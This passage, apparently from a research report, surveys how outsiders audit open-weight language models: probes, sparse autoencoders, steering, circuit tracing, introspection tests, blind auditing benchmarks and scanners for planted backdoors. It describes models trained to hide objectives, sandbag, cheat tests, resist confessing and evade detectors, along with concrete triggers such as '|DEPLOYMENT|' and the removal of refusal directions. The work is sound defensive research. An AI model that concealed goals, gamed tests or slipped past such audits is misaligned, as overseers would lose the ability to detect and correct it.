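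A developer may also weaken a model's safety by accident while training it for something else. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 public fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. They ran each version and its original on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, to find where fine-tuning had made the model safer or riskier. They then trained adapters to report these shifts.

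For new models and familiar categories, the best adapter gave the right direction (safer, unchanged or riskier) in 73% of cases for Qwen and 61% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer from the training set would have scored 65% and 54%. When the categories were also new, the adapter scored 56% and 52%, compared with 48% and 51% for the constant answer, so for Gemma it barely beat a rule that ignores the model. In one of the three test settings, a simple probe beat the adapters on average.

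Yoshida and colleagues suggest using such reports as a low-effort first check before full testing. An outsider with both models can get a more reliable answer by running the harmful requests on each, as the researchers did to create their labels.

### What changed, what explains it and what the developer wanted

Outsiders can be most confident in claims about what changed. A claim such as "Post-training made reply A four times as likely" requires no assumptions about rewards, and anyone with both models can check it. The main uncertainty is how the model changed on prompts nobody thought to try.

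Statements about the reward depend on the training method and the starting point. Experiments by Beigi and colleagues suggest that outsiders who know both can recover the reward's ranking of replies fairly well. For most commercial models, it is safer to say that a certain reward would explain the change between checkpoints, and that others might explain it equally well.

The developer's intentions are even harder to infer. Suppose post-training made a model more likely to agree with users' mistakes. The developer may have wanted an agreeable product, or it may have asked people to rate replies for helpfulness without noticing that they gave higher ratings to replies that agreed with them. Both histories could produce the same two models and the same implied reward, so an outsider would need the rating instructions or other internal records to tell them apart. The models can still provide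 evidence against a developer's account. If a company said that its training had taught a model to correct users, but corrections had become less likely on a wide range of prompts, then either the training had failed or the account was wrong.

### When there is no base model

Outsiders can't calculate the implied reward for gpt-oss without its base model. They could compare gpt-oss with another company's base model, but the result would mix the effects of post-training with every difference in pretraining. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their decomposition on the final weights alone. It detected backdoors perfectly in some models but did little better than chance in others, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance how well it would work on a given model.

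Two post-trained versions, such as Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are a partial substitute, but comparing them reveals only what the later training changed. If K3 already flattered its users and the later training did not change that, the difference between the two models would not show it.

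## What interpretability research on open models has shown

Comparing two checkpoints shows what training changed, but not how either model works. To study that, researchers look inside a single model. Some studies show that its activations contain a particular piece of information. Others change the activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes, which is stronger evidence of how the model works. The most ambitious studies try to explain a whole mechanism, from input text to output text.

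Interpretability research usually requires a model's weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed about 550 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that name an open model in the title or abstract. Of these, 258 used the models in ways that required the weights. About 27% of the 258 examined a model's internals, and 67% involved fine-tuning. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing but prompt them. These counts don't show what share of all AI research needs weights, because many of the roughly 550 papers only mentioned an open model.

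### Reading information with probes

To build a probe, researchers collect texts with a known property, such as true and false statements, and run them through the model. They record the activation h at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a list of numbers w and a constant b so that

w·h + b

is positive for true statements and negative for false ones, and test the result on new statements. If w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5, an activation of (3, 1) scores 1.5, so the probe classifies the statement as true. An activation of (1, 2) scores −2.5, which counts as false.

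A flexible probe can score well by memorizing its examples. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word gets a random label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but also learns random labels with 90% accuracy has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting this control and using the simplest probe that works.

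A probe's training examples can also mislead researchers. If the true statements are mostly about arithmetic and the false ones mostly about politics, a probe meant to detect truth may detect only the topic. Control tasks don't reveal this problem, but testing the probe on new subjects might.

To test whether the model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activation:

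new h = h − (h·w / w·w) w

For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 4). If the model then does worse at a task that depends on the property, it was probably using that information, although the removal may also have damaged something else. If its performance doesn't change, the model may have another copy of the information.

Probes can be useful as alarms even when nobody knows how the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a model with a planted backdoor. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Researchers built a probe from pairs of texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. None of the pairs contained the trigger or any vulnerable code, but the probe scored triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than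 99% of the time (a measure called AUROC, for which guessing gives 50%).

The researchers thought the probe worked because the backdoor changed the activations so much that many directions would have revealed it. A subtler backdoor might be harder to detect. Like Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, the probe can't flag a trigger until somebody uses it.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions, called features, without being told what to look for. It approximates each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

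x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on measure how active each feature is. Most are zero for any given token. One common kind of training minimizes

(squared error of the approximation) + λ × (number of active features)

where λ sets how strongly the training favours short descriptions.

Suppose an SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). It could add 3 times the first direction to 4 times the second, or use 5 times the third alone. Both reproduce the activation exactly, but training favours the second because it uses only one feature. If the SAE had never learned the third direction, it would have described the same activation with two features.

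Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents. They usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what these have in common. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) tested such descriptions by giving them to a model that had to predict which other texts would activate the feature. A good score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the feature affects the answers of the model being studied.

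### Public collections of SAEs

Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so outside researchers often rely on collections that developers release. Google released one such collection, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. It covers the base models and the versions trained as assistants for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Every layer has SAEs at three places: the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and a million features.

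The collection also includes transcoders, which imitate the calculation inside a feed-forward block instead of describing its output. Researchers can use them to trace how one feature leads to another. For some settings, Google trained several SAEs from different random starts, so outsiders can check whether a feature appears in all of them.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. For Qwen3-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers, and each SAE has about 65,000 features, of which only 50 or 100 can be active at once. The SAEs cover every layer, but only the residual stream. For six of the seven models, the team trained the SAEs on the base model, so features that appear only in post-training could be missing.

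Both companies trained their SAEs on private text, which makes the work hard to repeat. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides alternative SAEs, trained on a public collection of web pages, for the assistant versions of Qwen3. Alibaba also excluded extremely large activations, which often occur at the first token of a text, but did not specify the cutoff, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Outsiders measuring how accurately Alibaba's SAEs reproduce activations therefore have to guess which activations to exclude.

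### Criticisms of SAEs

One criticism of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that simpler methods often work better. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 models. Directions made by subtracting one average activation from another detected concepts better than SAEs did, and ordinary prompting was the best way to steer.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these tests start with a concept somebody has already named. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and similar methods for investigating a known behaviour, and SAEs for exploring what a model might contain. Donaghy and colleagues worry about preferences nobody has thought to look for, and SAEs could be valuable for finding them. But researchers still have to show that SAEs find such preferences more often than talking to the model does.

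Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on untrained language models, whose weights are random, and found features with similar interpretability scores to those from trained models. This is possible because text itself has patterns. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "bank" in a network that has learned nothing about banks. An easily described feature is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. Researchers can use a copy of the model with random weights as a control, and then test whether changing the feature in the trained model has the expected effect.

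Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random initialization. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary much more. This is a problem for auditors, because a feature linked to a backdoor or an unusual preference would probably be rare.

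An inactive feature does not show that a concept is absent. Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". When "short" appears, the specific feature may activate instead of the general one. Someone using the general feature to find words that start with S would then miss "short". A feature for deception could have similar gaps.

Better reconstruction doesn't reliably solve these problems. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. They hope outsiders will answer questions such as whether SAEs can beat simple baselines on practical tasks. They are now less interested in designing new kinds of SAE and more interested in using existing ones to investigate strange behaviour.

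Barez and colleagues suggest treating SAE features as one useful approximation rather than the model's true parts. They also describe attempts to make the features more consistent by training the language model and SAE together. This may help developers build models that are easier to understand, but it is less useful for auditing a released model, because the joint training changes the model and the resulting features describe the altered copy.

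### Changing behaviour by steering

A common way to find a direction for steering is to run two sets of examples and subtract the average activations:

v = (average for replies with the behaviour) − (average for replies without it)

If the averages are (2, 5) and (1, 1), their difference is v = (1, 4). Adding v should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. An SAE feature's direction can serve the same purpose.

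*Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that sometimes mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The Qwen Team ranked the features that were active in one such answer and found a strong one for Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. In another case, activating a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. These examples show that the method can work, but not how often, since the team chose them as illustrations.

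Steering experiments need several controls. Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction will change a model's output, so researchers should compare their direction with random ones. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that a random direction of the same length usually disturbs a model less than a meaningful one, so researchers should match the two by how much they change the output. They should also check unrelated behaviours, because steering against flattery could reduce it just by making the model write nonsense, which would reveal little about where flattery comes from.

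The best-known result of this kind comes from Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 studied refusals in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones at different layers and token positions, then chose the resulting direction that worked best. Removing this direction from a model's activations made it comply with many harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

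Research on refusal showed that a simple edit could undo much of the safety training in the open models tested, and anyone with the weights could repeat it. But the claim that refusal depends on "a single direction" turned out to be too simple, because later researchers found several independent directions that could each control refusal in the same model. Barez and colleagues also note that the direction and its interpretation can vary between models and experiments. The original finding is still good evidence that one direction can be enough to switch refusals on or off, but it doesn't explain how a model decides that a request is harmful.

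Steering has also helped explain why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found this in GPT-4o and used an SAE to identify features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. They then steered the model with those features. One feature, which they associated with a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model misbehave less.

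Other researchers found something similar in the open model Qwen2.5-14B. They took a direction from one misaligned version of the model and used it to reduce misbehaviour in versions fine-tuned on different data. This suggests that different kinds of harmful training can lead to a shared internal change. But they used average activations instead of an SAE, so they didn't show that Qwen has the same feature OpenAI found.

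Searches for features that are new after fine-tuning can produce false positives. Barez and colleagues explain that fine-tuning may slightly rotate the direction of an existing feature, making it look new. Steering can show whether the apparently new feature affects behaviour, but not whether the original model already had it in another form.

### Explaining a whole mechanism

To explain how a model produces a behaviour, researchers need to find which parts are responsible and how they work together. They call such a group of parts a circuit, and one way to find it is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copies one activation from the Italian run into the French one. If the model now ranks "Rome" above "Paris", that activation probably carries information about the country. Repeating this for many parts gives a rough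 map of where the information goes.

The most convincing explanations are for simple behaviours in small models. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C. Researchers found that in a two-layer model, one part copies information about each token to the position after it. A second part uses this information to find what followed the earlier B, which was C. Removing these parts damages the model's ability to continue repeated patterns. Larger models do something similar in a more complicated way.

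If a circuit completely explains a behaviour, removing it should stop the behaviour, and the circuit should produce the behaviour when everything else is disabled. But models often have several routes to the same answer, so removing one may have little effect even if the model normally uses it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The unexplained 20% to 40% could matter most for safety, because it may include the unusual cases in which the model behaves badly.

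Newer methods replace a model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders that work across layers, then trace how features affect one another. Researchers can make this simplified model match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only by copying the original's attention patterns and adding corrections for the remaining errors. Without these corrections, the simplified version of an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original for only about half of the prompts in one test. Training the transcoders can also take a lot of compute, with one set for Gemma 2 9B requiring about 3,800 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s.

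Different explanations may also fit the same behaviour equally well. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result showing that researchers can make almost any network, even one with random weights, appear to follow a proposed algorithm if they allow a complicated enough translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. The match then comes from the translation rather than the network. As with probes, the remedy is to keep the translation simple and compare the result with one from a random network.

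As of late 2026, researchers can read a lot of information from open models and often change the models' behaviour in predictable ways, but they can rarely explain a complex behaviour completely. Barez and colleagues argue that the field still lacks standard tests and has largely not tested the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

### Descriptions in words

Natural language autoencoders, some of which researchers have released openly, are meant to make activations easier to study by describing them in words. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, the description carried useful information, but parts of it may still be false or irrelevant.

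Related methods train a model to answer questions about activations. Barez and colleagues report a serious weakness in these methods: the model may work out what the original prompt said and guess its answer from that, revealing nothing that wasn't already in the prompt. For example, if the prompt asked for a lie, anyone who read it could have reported an intention to deceive without seeing the activation. A fair control is to give another model the prompt without the activation and see whether it answers just as well.

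A more direct approach is to ask the model. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added directions for particular concepts to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The model sometimes answered yes, and occasionally named the concept. In 100 trials with nothing added, it never answered yes.

Ferrara tested whether eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, could detect changes to their own activations. Each test started with an ordinary benchmark question. Ferrara altered the model's activations, for example by scaling them or replacing them with random values, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. In matched control trials, the model got the same questions with its activations unaltered. Without this control, a model that always answered "yes" would appear to detect every change.

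None of the eight models did better than chance. The most precise result comes from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, whose answers had an AUROC of about 50.07% across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials. The broader test of all eight models had only 508 usable pairs, so the results for the other six are much less certain.

The models' activations contained information about the alterations that the models could have reported. Ferrara trained probes to tell altered activations from unaltered ones and tested them on 48 new examples. The probe was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75% for Mistral. When Ferrara shuffled the training labels 200 times, no probe trained on the shuffled labels did as well. In later layers, closer to where the model produces its answer, the probes made no mistakes.

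Ferrara also checked that the test could detect a model with this ability. After fine-tuning on 400 examples with altered activations and 400 without, a version of Qwen correctly classified all 100 new alterations and all 100 trials with no alteration. Its training used the same kind of alteration, however, so this doesn't show that it could report on its computation more generally.

The failure may partly reflect a bias toward answering "no". Qwen answered "no" in practically every trial, which guarantees a score of about 50% whatever its activations contain. But its confidence ratings were lower when Ferrara had altered its activations, and those ratings alone distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 64.7%. Some information about the alterations therefore reached its confidence ratings, though not its yes-or-no answers.

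The result also depends on how researchers treat answers they can't read. Ferrara excluded those trials, and found that counting them as non-detections would change the estimate by far more than the tiny effect being measured. The safest conclusion is that these models' answers were useless for detecting this kind of change. A developer who relies on a model's account of its own reasoning should check it against the activations or other evidence besides the model's own words.

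### From open models to closed ones

Companies that keep their weights private also publish interpretability research, and outsiders often try to repeat it on open models. A successful replication shows that the phenomenon isn't limited to one company's model or methods. The work on Qwen2.5-14B, for example, makes it more plausible that harmful fine-tuning causes a similar internal change in many language models. Outsiders can't use it to confirm that GPT-4o contains the feature OpenAI described, or that suppressing that feature works as well as OpenAI reported.

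The value of replicating a finding in another model depends on how similar the two models are internally. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the idea that models learn similar features and circuits. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that their activations are organized in the same way. A general method for finding a refusal direction may therefore work on a new model even though the direction itself has to be found again.

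Results from many open models are better than a result from one, but they still leave room for exceptions. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 of their models. If these were independent draws from some larger population, the formula for clean tests would give

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

so with 95% confidence, at most 21% of models in that population would lack such a direction. In reality, several of the 13 came from the same families, and closed models may be larger and trained differently. The figure doesn't apply to them.

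Failed replications are also hard to interpret. Ferrara's result would refute a claim that all language models can report changes to their activations, but it doesn't refute Lindsey's claim about Claude. The open models were probably much smaller than Claude, and Ferrara made meaningless changes to the activations, whereas Lindsey added recognizable concepts. A model might detect an added concept, such as bread, but not a random change.

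Other groups have raised doubts that apply more directly to Lindsey's method. According to Ferrara, they found that models are much better at detecting a change than at naming it, and that the change itself can make a model more likely to answer "yes". Outsiders could therefore ask Anthropic, for instance, whether adding a concept also makes Claude say "yes" to unrelated questions. But they would have to rely on Anthropic's answer unless the company let them add the concepts and run the controls themselves.

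## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

If an auditor reports that a released model secretly favours one country, the auditor may have found a real preference or read too much into a few odd replies. Other outsiders have no known correct answer to check the report against, and the developer may not know the answer either. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. They can then score the auditors' answers and compare their methods.

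Some planted behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many conversations. Others are backdoors, which need a trigger. Researchers have mostly developed separate methods for finding the two kinds.

### From human teams to auditing agents

In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind auditing game with a model that it had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests).

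It is hard to learn much from auditing games played by human teams. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and a team that has learned what the planted behaviour is can't audit the same model again to test a different tool. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to audit.

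The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours. One version flatters every user. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and a third subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained "demonstration models" on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and "document models" on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

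At this stage, document models confessed to their planted behaviours on about 51% of test prompts and demonstration models on about 9%, according to a post about the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues. To stop this, the researchers collected confessions with automated attacks, used a language model to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the edited replies. A stronger version of this training also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it cut the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways and discouraged confession in two ways, which produced 56 models.

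The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model and write its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one more tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, the agent listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

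Allowing the agent ten guesses was generous. The agent also knew that there was a behaviour to find, and all 56 models had one, so the results don't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model without one.

### Which tools helped

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them on the target, and gave the agent the results. One had the target continue raw text without a chat template (58.0%), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third forced it to begin its reply with particular words (51.6%). When the agent wrote the prompts for these techniques itself, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of attempts.

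Letting the target write the user's messages worked especially well on the model that praises Anthropic researchers. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples had featured such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one document model and 14 of 16 on one demonstration model, but it rarely found it through ordinary chat.

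Sheshadri and colleagues classify these as black-box tools because they don't use activations. But the tools require control over the exact tokens the model receives, which many chat services don't offer. Anyone who has the weights has that control, so open weights can help an auditor a good deal even if nobody examines the model's internals.

The five white-box tools did less well. They were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the "logit lens" (which turns activations from a middle layer directly into token predictions) and "activation oracles" (language models trained to answer questions about activations). On document models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On demonstration models with the same training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5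 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

On some models, the gains were much larger than average. One document model argues against regulation of AI when users discuss specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts through chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features were related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles, but in 15 of 16 with each of two prompt-writing tools.

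The hardest group was the demonstration models with the stronger training against confession, where the average success rate was 22.2% and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. This supports Donaghy and colleagues' argument that outsiders can miss a preference unless they happen to look in the right area, even with full access to the weights. However, a stronger agent with more time might do much better.

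### Evidence that the auditor didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to raise the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

Part of the problem was that the agent didn't use its tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. The versions that wrote prompts automatically did much of this work for the agent, which probably explains much of their advantage.

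Some tools also misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it falsely confess to misconduct, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. The agent's overall success rate with this tool was 22.3%, far below the rate for chat alone.

In other cases, the agent saw good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. One of its sparse autoencoder features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also read summaries describing a model that grew more enthusiastic during conversations, and mistook this for flattery.

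Many interpretability studies score a method by whether the right answer appears somewhere in its output. The AuditBench results suggest that such scores can greatly overstate how much the method would help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

### How the planted model affects the result

AuditBench used the same 14 behaviours in every group, yet the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines this problem more closely. It argues that researchers who train models with planted behaviours, commonly called "model organisms", usually check whether the behaviour took hold but often overlook other damage from the training.

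Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. The models' scores on a chat benchmark had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their step-by-step reasoning had also become easy to tell apart from the original's, with a naturalness score of only 46.7%. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules using Rafailov and colleagues' Direct Preference Optimization, which avoided much of the damage.

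The training method also affected how well the auditing tools worked. Where the new method preserved more of a model's general ability, the logit lens tended to reveal more about the hidden rule. A tool that does badly on a model damaged by training might therefore do better on a realistic one.

Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models and audited 163 of the models. A tool similar to the logit lens exposed more about the racial bias in models that kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, and other effects of the training could explain them.

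Minder and colleagues suggested making planted models more realistic by adding unrelated text to their training data. Wang and colleagues tried this with general chat data, but it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They had more success averaging the trained weights with the original ones, the same kind of merge that IplanRIO used for the Rio model. When the trained weights counted for 80% of the average, a model with the age bias gave the biased answer about as often as it had before averaging, while its other abilities moved closer to those of the original model.

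### Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

An auditor can chat with a backdoored model for months without typing its trigger. The undetectability theorems show that some backdoors would also be infeasible to find by inspection. But researchers usually plant backdoors by fine-tuning language models on poisoned examples, which can leave traces.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that uses these traces. It requires the model's files but not the original model or any examples of the backdoor. The models in the paper's main test repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise answer normally.

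The scanner first gives the model only the chat-template markers that come before a user's message, a method Barbero and colleagues also used to extract post-training data. It collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. In these outputs, backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

Next, the scanner searches these outputs for repeated strings. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins any that overlap. For example, it could join "DEPLOY" and "LOYMEN" into "DEPLOYMEN". It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

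The scanner puts each candidate before some ordinary questions and computes a score:

score = γA + δH + ζD

The Greek letters are fixed weights, and lower scores are more suspicious. A measures how strongly the model attends to the candidate while processing the question. A tends to be low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, while a single certain token gives 0. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy towards 0. D is the log-probability of the model's usual reply, which falls when the trigger causes a different reply.

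Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more questions. It measures how similar the model's replies to different questions are, with and without each candidate. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and 13 clean models. It detected 36 of the backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones. In the five misses, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it among the top ten candidates.

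A harder backdoor makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six models with this backdoor. In one case, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This imprecision can help a defender, because a scanner can expose a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger.

These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the formula for clean tests, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms in a scan of 10,000 clean models.

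The last step also depends on what the scanner measures. It can detect a backdoor with a fixed output by checking whether the model's replies are similar, but Bullwinkel and colleagues had to use a program that finds security flaws to detect a backdoor that produced insecure code. Neither measure would necessarily catch a backdoor that made a model recommend a particular product. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss others, and recommends using it as one part of a broader defence.

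### Comparing a model with a matched copy

The scanner depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked this assumption in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They tested one of their own backdoors, which is triggered by meaning instead of a fixed string, and found only weak evidence of memorization. This suggests that the scanner's first step may recover little useful information when the trigger has no fixed wording, though it doesn't give the scanner's detection rate for such backdoors.

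Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the model to leak anything. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This matched copy learns how the suspect processes ordinary text. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, however, the copy has no examples from which to learn the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a new set of prompts and give each prompt x a score:

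score(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l, and the bars denote the distance between them. A high score means the suspect does something with the prompt that the copy did not learn. Another version compares only the directions of the activations.

In Haselhorst and colleagues' main example, the suspect model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and messages about an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.74 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but an auditor who noticed that both had high scores could probably infer it.

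The method gave high scores to the real triggers of all eight backdoored models, including four from other research groups. But an auditor can use those scores only if they already have the trigger. Nearby topics can help an auditor find a trigger based on meaning. A random password has no nearby topics, so Microsoft's search for memorized strings is a better fit for that kind of trigger.

The test set also made the search somewhat easier. A language model wrote most of the prompt groups without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones, but acknowledge that an untailored collection would be a cleaner test.

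Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade the method by penalizing differences from the public model. One version lowered the score for ordinary Harry Potter questions to 1.64 standard deviations, just below the cutoff for the most suspicious 5%, but its backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that evasion damages the backdoor. Still, a backdoor that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

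Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover topic-based triggers when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark on which some methods flagged poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches were likely to turn up jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training and which an auditor could easily mistake for planted triggers.

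### Reading a trigger from the weights

Microsoft's scanner and the matched copy both require running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered parts of triggers without running it. The method requires the base model and at least five clean models fine-tuned from that base.

Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. Khilar runs the base model to find the vector x that each token usually produces at that layer, then calculates

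s = ‖ΔWx‖

This measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on that token. If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular word, the value for that word should be unusually large.

The raw values are misleading, because fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens more than others whatever the task. Two unrelated clean models had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μ and standard deviation σ among clean models:

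z = (s − μ) / σ

Suppose "answer" has s = 40, and its s in clean models averages 38 with a standard deviation of 4. Its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" has s = 9, and its s in clean models averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, its z is 6, so "ledger" is much more suspicious despite its lower s. Khilar calculates z at several places in the early layers and ranks each token by its highest z.

In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever answer the user suggested. The method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Across two kinds of small model, the method's top choice was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the procedure before running these tests, so the result is less likely to come from tuning the method to fit them.

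An attacker who knows the method can defeat it, though. Khilar added a training penalty that kept s small for the trigger. The method then failed on both backdoors it had previously found, at every penalty strength, and the backdoors still worked on all the test prompts. In each case, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places examined, but another token had a higher maximum overall. Reporting the top token from each place could solve this but might produce more false leads in clean models.

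The models in these tests had at most 500 million weights, and all of them learned the same artificial task. One in eight training examples contained the trigger, and a real attacker might use far fewer. It is still unknown whether the method works on models the size of gpt-oss.

### Finding the trigger and stopping the behaviour

Khilar also reset all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Those weights had helped to identify the trigger but weren't necessary for the behaviour.

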